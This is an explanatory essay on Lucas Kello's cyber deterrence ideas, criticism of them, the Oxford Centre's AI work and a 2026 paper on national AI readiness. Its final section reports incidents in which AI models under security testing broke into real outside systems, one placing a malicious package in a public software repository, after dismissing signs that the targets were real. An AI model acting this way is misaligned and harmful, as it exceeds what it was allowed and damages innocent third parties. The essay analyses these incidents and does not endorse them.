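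Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two leading advocates of persistence, reject deterrence as a strategy for cyberspace. According to Uribe and colleagues, they argue that deterrence uses threats to avoid a fight, but states in cyberspace are already in constant contact, so there is no fight left to avoid. They also argue that states that hold back let others set the rules. In *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, Fischerkeller (2023) writes that nuclear security depends on what is in the opponent's mind, while security in cyberspace depends on continually keeping the initiative. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works, would reserve deterrence, explicitly including cumulative deterrence, for military crises and armed conflict.

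Kello replies, correctly, that persistent engagement was in its third year when he wrote and had not driven attackers away. But its advocates expect the contest to continue and want to gain an advantage in it, so continued attacks don't refute them. Kello also can't show that his own strategy would do better, since no state is known to have tried it. Even a trial might not settle the matter, because if attacks fell after a punishment, better defences might be the reason. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, argues that the United States needs better ways to tell whether its cyber deterrence is working.

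### Law, signals and escalation

Eichensehr, a law professor, sees much merit in punctuated deterrence as policy because it would make responses more likely and more substantial, but she objects to it on legal grounds. A state may take countermeasures only to make the offender comply with the law, and purely punitive ones are forbidden. The longer a victim waits, the more its response looks like punishment. In the invented example, the government acted more than a year after the hospital attack had ended.

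Kello doesn't answer her by name in *Cyber legalism*, and he accepts that countermeasures may not serve to deter. His closest reply is that the law on unpeace is so contested that a state which goes beyond the Western reading breaks only its own interpretation. This is coherent, but if the law doesn't clearly forbid the victim's response, it probably didn't clearly forbid the original attack either, and Western governments would have to stop saying that it did.

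Her objection also covers only part of the proposal, the acts that would be unlawful without an excuse, such as disabling another country's servers. A government could avoid much of the legal problem by choosing penalties that need no excuse, such as tougher bargaining over arms control or closer security ties with Japan.

Signalling is harder to fix. Kello, following the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, recognises that a clear threshold encourages an opponent to go right up to it, while a vague one may make the opponent cautious. He wants governments to be certain to punish but flexible about when. But the two sides will count the opponent's operations differently, because the victim may miss some, discover others months late and blame the opponent for a few it didn't commit. An opponent that doesn't know how many operations have been counted against it may mistake the penalty for a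 new attack.

NATO's experience suggests that vagueness has drawbacks too. The alliance says a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause but deliberately doesn't say how severe the attack would have to be. Eisenmann (2025) argues in *The Lawful Losers* that opponents exploit this uncertainty and may read it as hesitation when NATO means to show resolve.

Governments may also struggle to convince their own side that the threshold matters. Uribe and colleagues describe war games in which officials and leaders from critical industries generally agreed that no amount of economic damage would count as a national security event, but that a single death would. Kello's strategy is meant to answer the economic harm that these participants would not treat as a national security matter.

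Kello's policy could cause escalation, because a penalty for four operations will be larger than any one of them deserved, and he would often deliver it outside cyberspace. Schelling thought that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the response matched the attack. The Cato Institute notes that American cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme did not cause escalation, but those were attempts at sabotage, and an openly announced punishment puts more pressure on a government to respond. Kello leaves it to future historians to decide whether his policy "prevents more conflict than it risks".

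### Has any government adopted it?

None of the governments described in the 2025 policy studies follows Kello's procedure. The Stimson Center reports that persistent engagement is the prevailing wisdom and that governments have put their resources into defence, resilience and offensive capabilities. Eisenmann finds that the United States operates continuously below the level of armed conflict, Britain builds cyber operations into wider military ones, and Germany keeps to a "resolutely defensive" position under close parliamentary control. According to *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Security*, the Netherlands does stress deterrence, but through military cyber capabilities rather than a running count of offences.

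The closest match to Kello's proposal is a recommendation to the British government in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. The paper calls for deterrence that is "cumulative, iterative, tailored" and that uses means outside cyberspace. But it aims to deter a repeat of an attack that disrupts essential services and threatens lives, which is far more serious than most of the operations Kello wants to punish.

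## What have Kello and the Centre said about state use of AI?

Kello's plan for punishing hostile cyber operations assumes that somebody ordered them, but AI can act in ways that nobody ordered. He has written much less about AI than about cyber operations. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists "artificial intelligence and algorithmic conflict" among his research interests, but his list of publications includes only one journal article about AI, written with four other people. The Centre held many events on AI, but visiting speakers gave most of the opinions.

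### The Centre's partnership and seminars

The Centre's closest tie to a government that used AI was its partnership with Smart Dubai. The Centre for Technology and Global Affairs (2018) announced that the two would share expertise in AI, blockchain, big data and drones and hold joint workshops. Kello said the Centre would draw on Smart Dubai's technical knowledge and, in return, offer its research on how new technologies affect international affairs, public policy and regulation. Neither he nor Kluz, the Centre's donor, mentioned limits on what a government may do to its residents with AI. Such limits are an obvious concern in an emirate with a hereditary ruler, but partners seldom discuss them in a press release.

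Some seminars listed in the site index of the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs were closer to the topic of state use of AI, including "Anonymity in the Age of Ubiquitous Facial Recognition" and "Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism and the Future of Political Systems". None of the titles reads like a statement of the Centre's own position, and no such statement has been found elsewhere.

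Kello and the Centre have come closest to a position on state use of AI when discussing research methods. In April 2018 Kello chaired a talk by Tantum Collins of the AI company DeepMind, who urged scholars of international relations to use machine learning because it could make their work more rigorous and their predictions better. The Centre's write-up, *Tantum Collins from DeepMind discusses AI, the Study of International Affairs*, describes support for such research as one of the Centre's "core academic missions". This commits the Centre to a way of studying politics, but not to a view on whether a foreign ministry or an army should rely on the same tools.

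In January 2020, Neil Renic gave a talk on when to regulate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the Centre's notice, Renic used six historical cases to compare rules made before a weapon's first use in battle, during its early use, and after long and widespread use.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Renic had already argued that regulators should act when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent but nobody has yet used one. Regulators who act earlier know too little about the harm a technology will do, and by the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive. The main precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. States had rejected a ban for almost a decade because they thought such lasers were science fiction, but they changed their minds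 once the weapons were close to going on sale.

The precedent is encouraging, but very few bans of this kind have succeeded. Renic also conceded that autonomous weapons may not horrify people as permanent blindness did, since they injure people much as other weapons do. Governments may also not notice when to act, because an army can add autonomy to existing weapons a little at a time, whereas a laser is sold as a distinct product.

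### How the 2026 paper measures readiness

Kello's only journal article on AI, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, appeared in *Frontiers in Political Science* on 29 July 2026. In it, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues examine which countries have AI readiness, meaning the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions that let a government adopt and govern AI. They also examine whether AI readiness goes together with good government and diplomatic influence.

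The contributions statement credits Kello with helping to conceive, research and write the paper. Seyed-Ali Sadegh-Zadeh, a computer scientist at the University of Staffordshire, did the formal analysis alone. The other authors are Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the computer scientist Neil Gordon and the political scientist David Campbell. Some passages on cyber policy closely resemble Kello's earlier work, but the statement doesn't attribute individual passages, so the paper's positions belong to all five.

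The researchers compared five measures:

- the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights compiles and which scores 193 governments from 0 to 100
- the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index
- a score they built from Stanford University's AI Index, using private investment, research publications, talent and the number of national AI policies
- the United Nations E-Government Development Index (EGDI), which covers online public services, telecommunications and education
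- the World Bank's figures for broadband subscriptions per 100 people

About 149 countries had all the data and formed the core sample.

The five measures agreed closely. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently scores rise and fall together, of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For five scores on a common scale, that implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs. The researchers also combined the five measures into a single score for each country, weighted to capture as much of the variation between countries as possible. This score, the first principal component, captured about 76 per cent of it.

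But the agreement doesn't show that the number measures AI readiness specifically. Broadband and e-government reflect general digital development, and countries with plenty of both tend to do well on most indices. In *Are We Ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2026) compared seven leading AI readiness and governance rankings and found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent. The choice of indices probably explains much of the difference. Levy Yeyati also worries that countries may "invest for the index", improving whatever raises their score rather than what their people need.

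On the 2023 index, the United States scored 84.8, Singapore 82.0 and the United Kingdom about 78.6. Finland, Canada, France, South Korea, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands scored between 74 and 78. China scored about 70, partly because of low marks for open government and ethical AI. Syria scored about 18. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues conclude that readiness is "multipolar", with capable states in several regions, though the gap between the top and the bottom is very large.

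### Does readiness bring influence?

Countries that score well on readiness also score well on digital government. A 10-point rise in the readiness index goes with a rise of about 0.06 to 0.08 in EGDI, which runs from 0 to 1. The link remains when the researchers control for income per head, population and region.

Much of the association is built in, however, because EGDI is both one of the five measures of readiness and the main outcome that readiness is supposed to predict. EGDI also shares components with the Oxford Insights index. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues admit that some of the associations are "partly mechanical" and report tests meant to allow for the overlap. They also say that education and infrastructure account for most of the relationship. Both would help a government put its services online even if AI didn't exist, so little of the relationship is left to attribute to AI.

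One of the headline results appears to contain an error. The researchers predict EGDI from a single readiness score and report a standardised coefficient of about 0.82, meaning that a country one standard deviation higher on readiness is typically 0.82 standard deviations higher on EGDI. They also report an R-squared of about 0.82, meaning that readiness accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in EGDI. But with only one predictor, R-squared is the square of the standardised coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.82 gives an R-squared of about 0.67, and an R-squared of 0.82 requires a coefficient of about 0.91. Either one figure is wrong or the two come from different models. The association is strong in both cases, so the discrepancy casts more doubt on the paper's checking than on its conclusion.

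Political stability is a more independent outcome. Its correlation with readiness is about 0.65, which corresponds to roughly 42 per cent of the variation. The researchers had only limited data on diplomacy itself, which showed that AI-ready countries tend to have more diplomatic missions abroad. They also note that high-scoring states founded and run many of the bodies that write international rules for AI, such as the Global Partnership on AI. But rich countries have founded many international organisations, and they had embassies long before they had AI strategies.

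To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers built a panel that followed the same countries from 2019 to 2023. They used a fixed-effects model to compare each country with its own earlier record, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as geography. If readiness improves government, a country whose readiness has grown unusually fast should soon have unusually good results. They also ran an event study, which compared countries up to three years before and after they adopted their first national AI strategy, using countries without a strategy as a control group.

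Both methods produced effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that readiness is useless. The main panel model used about 495 observations from 177 countries, fewer than three per country. The UN publishes EGDI only every two years, so the researchers reused the 2022 figure for 2023. An effect that took five years to appear would have been nearly impossible to detect with these data.

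The placebo test adds less than the researchers suggest. They checked whether readiness in 2023 "predicted" EGDI in 2022, which it shouldn't if readiness comes first and better government follows. They found no significant relationship and took this as support for their interpretation. But a placebo test is useful when the real test finds an effect and the placebo doesn't. Here neither found one, so the results don't show which comes first. The 2023 EGDI value is also a copy of the 2022 value, so the forward and backward tests partly rely on the same number.

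Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues mostly describe this fairly. They call readiness a "latent capacity" that may bring influence later, and don't claim that it does so now. Some of their conclusions are bolder: they write that the world is probably seeing the birth of a new multipolar order, and they urge governments to make AI readiness a foreign-policy priority. The panel and event study don't support that advice, though a government might have other good reasons to follow it.

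### Many users, few producers

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues accept that a small number of firms and countries control advanced chips, chipmaking tools and large cloud services, which complicates the argument for a multipolar order. They describe many states using AI that rests on an "oligopolistic production base". Even a well-prepared government may therefore depend on computing power that another country can cut off, as the United States did when it restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022 and 2023. They add that China's control of critical minerals could "potentially nullify" the multipolarity they describe.

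That is a large concession, because scholars usually count poles by which states have enough power to shape the system. A country that depends on foreign AI is hardly a pole just because its civil servants use it well. The paper itself distinguishes readiness from power. Its evidence supports the claim that many governments are prepared to use AI, but not that power over AI is widely shared.

The difference is clearer in newer data. The paper appeared in 2026 but relies on a 2023 index, which predates the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that drew worldwide attention in 2025. In the 2025 edition of the same index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) call AI leadership "increasingly bipolar", with the United States and China as the two dominant forces, although their heading still uses the word "multipolar". The United States again came first, with a score of 88.36, and China rose from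 23rd to eighth. The two countries took the top two places for AI infrastructure and for developing and spreading the technology. China's overall rank suffered mainly from a score of 49 for public sector adoption, and Iida and colleagues think it understates the country's capabilities because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

Part of China's rise may come from a change in the index's method. The index used to measure how ready a government was to use AI in public services and now measures how far it can harness AI to benefit the public, so scores from 2023 and 2025 aren't directly comparable. Oxford Insights also replaced the version it published in December 2025 because it contained incorrect scores. France came second and the United Kingdom third, so the new edition still supports the paper's finding that several regions have well-prepared governments.

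Data on computing power support the concession more strongly. Landymore's *AI Is Turbocharging Global Inequality* reports that Oxford University researchers found data centres able to run generative AI in only 32 countries, a count first covered by the New York Times. The European Union had 28 such centres, the United States 26 and China 22, together more than half of those the researchers mapped. The count gives a small centre the same weight as one with 200,000 chips, so it probably makes computing power look more evenly spread than it is.

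The paper fits Kello's older argument that private companies are becoming independent actors. It names OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA as companies that can act outside the state's control and sometimes against its interests. Companies lead in AI, whereas only governments could build nuclear weapons. This resembles what Kello calls the sovereignty gap, although a company that needs government permission to export its chips is not yet sovereign.

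### Limits on how states use AI

Citing Kello's two books, Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues argue that a powerful new tool that is badly governed can harm a country and international order more than having no such tool, so they do not treat readiness as good in itself. They see AI as a continuation of earlier technological change, from the printing press and the telegraph to nuclear technology and cyberspace. They think its wide range of uses and rapid spread may make its effects larger, but they reject the idea that it breaks with history.

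They would allow a government to use AI only if the use has a lawful basis and is proportionate to its purpose. A person must also review consequential decisions, and citizens must be able to contest them and obtain redress. Independent bodies must oversee the whole system, and outsiders must be able to audit the algorithms. Without such safeguards, the researchers say, higher readiness is not desirable.

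China is their example of a state that combines high readiness with pervasive surveillance. The United Arab Emirates, home of Smart Dubai, has the same problem in the 2025 index. It scored 97 for public sector adoption, the second-highest in the world, but only 43 for resilience, which covers how well a government manages the social and security risks of AI. Governments score well on the EGDI and similar measures for providing efficient services, but the scores don't reflect whether a citizen may challenge a machine's decision.

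The paper also recommends keeping analogue systems, either alongside AI or as a backup. A tax office that can still work on paper depends less on a single company or foreign supplier. The idea resembles the data embassies in Kello's *Striking Back*, since both let a government carry on after losing its main systems. Analogue systems are expensive to maintain, because staff have to keep practising a method they rarely need, and the paper doesn't discuss who would pay.

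The paper's comparison with cyber policy is more detailed. Germany's first national cyber strategy, in 2011, covered only systems linked to the internet. According to the paper, this left out critical infrastructure such as the industrial controls at the Isar 2 nuclear power station. Operators of critical infrastructure came under binding duties only in 2015 and 2016. The lesson is that a government that defines a technology badly will protect the wrong things. This applies easily to AI, a term that covers everything from translation software to weapons.

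The paper is less consistent about international rules. It calls for norms against AI-driven information warfare, "analogous to agreements on cyber warfare". Yet it notes that states agreed in 2015 that international law applies in cyberspace, then kept interfering in elections and stealing data. Kello made the same complaint when he criticised cyber legalism. If the cyber agreements failed for the reasons he gives, similar agreements on AI need a means of enforcement. The paper suggests that states jointly name those behind manipulative campaigns and respond with proportionate countermeasures, a milder response than the penalties Kello proposed for cyber operations.

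Military use gets little attention beyond a remark that autonomous weapons may need a new treaty. On 23 February 2026, Kello joined Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, and the arms control expert Patricia Lewis on an Oxford panel, which the politics department listed as *How will AI affect defence, foreign and security policy?* St Antony's College told guests on its registration page that it would not stream or record the seminar, and no written account of Kello's remarks has been found.

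### AI models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a kind of cyber incident that Kello did not foresee in his books. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had dismissed signs that the targets were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google had similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*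 (September 2026).

Kello has not publicly applied his three orders of revolution to these incidents, so the following application is not his own view.

The incidents best fit third-order disruption, in which a technology makes dealings between rational states harder to predict. Governments usually judge an intruder's intentions partly by finding out who it is, but here a correct identification could mislead them. If a test model had entered a Chinese port's computers and investigators had correctly traced it to an American AI company, they might well have inferred a hostile purpose that nobody had. There is no sign that any government made this mistake in 2026, and prompt disclosure by the companies would make it less likely.

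Second-order revision hardly applies, because no state was using the models to overturn the rules of international order.

The evidence for a first-order change is mixed. Private companies caused the break-ins, and for the four Claude cases the public depends largely on Anthropic's own explanation. This looks like the sovereignty gap. The break-ins also bear out Kello's warning that companies operating outside their own networks may harm innocent people, even though these companies never meant to leave their networks. But British government testers reported a separate case, so states had some role. The models were also not new players in Kello's sense. The hacktivists and technology firms he describes have their own aims, which can conflict with a government's, whereas these models were recklessly pursuing tasks their makers had set.

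The incidents would cause more trouble for punctuated deterrence. A government following Kello's plan would have to decide whether to count an accidental break-in by a foreign company's AI toward its running total of an opponent's operations. If it counts accidents, it may punish a state that ordered nothing, but excluding them gives hostile states a reason to describe their next operation as a test that went wrong.
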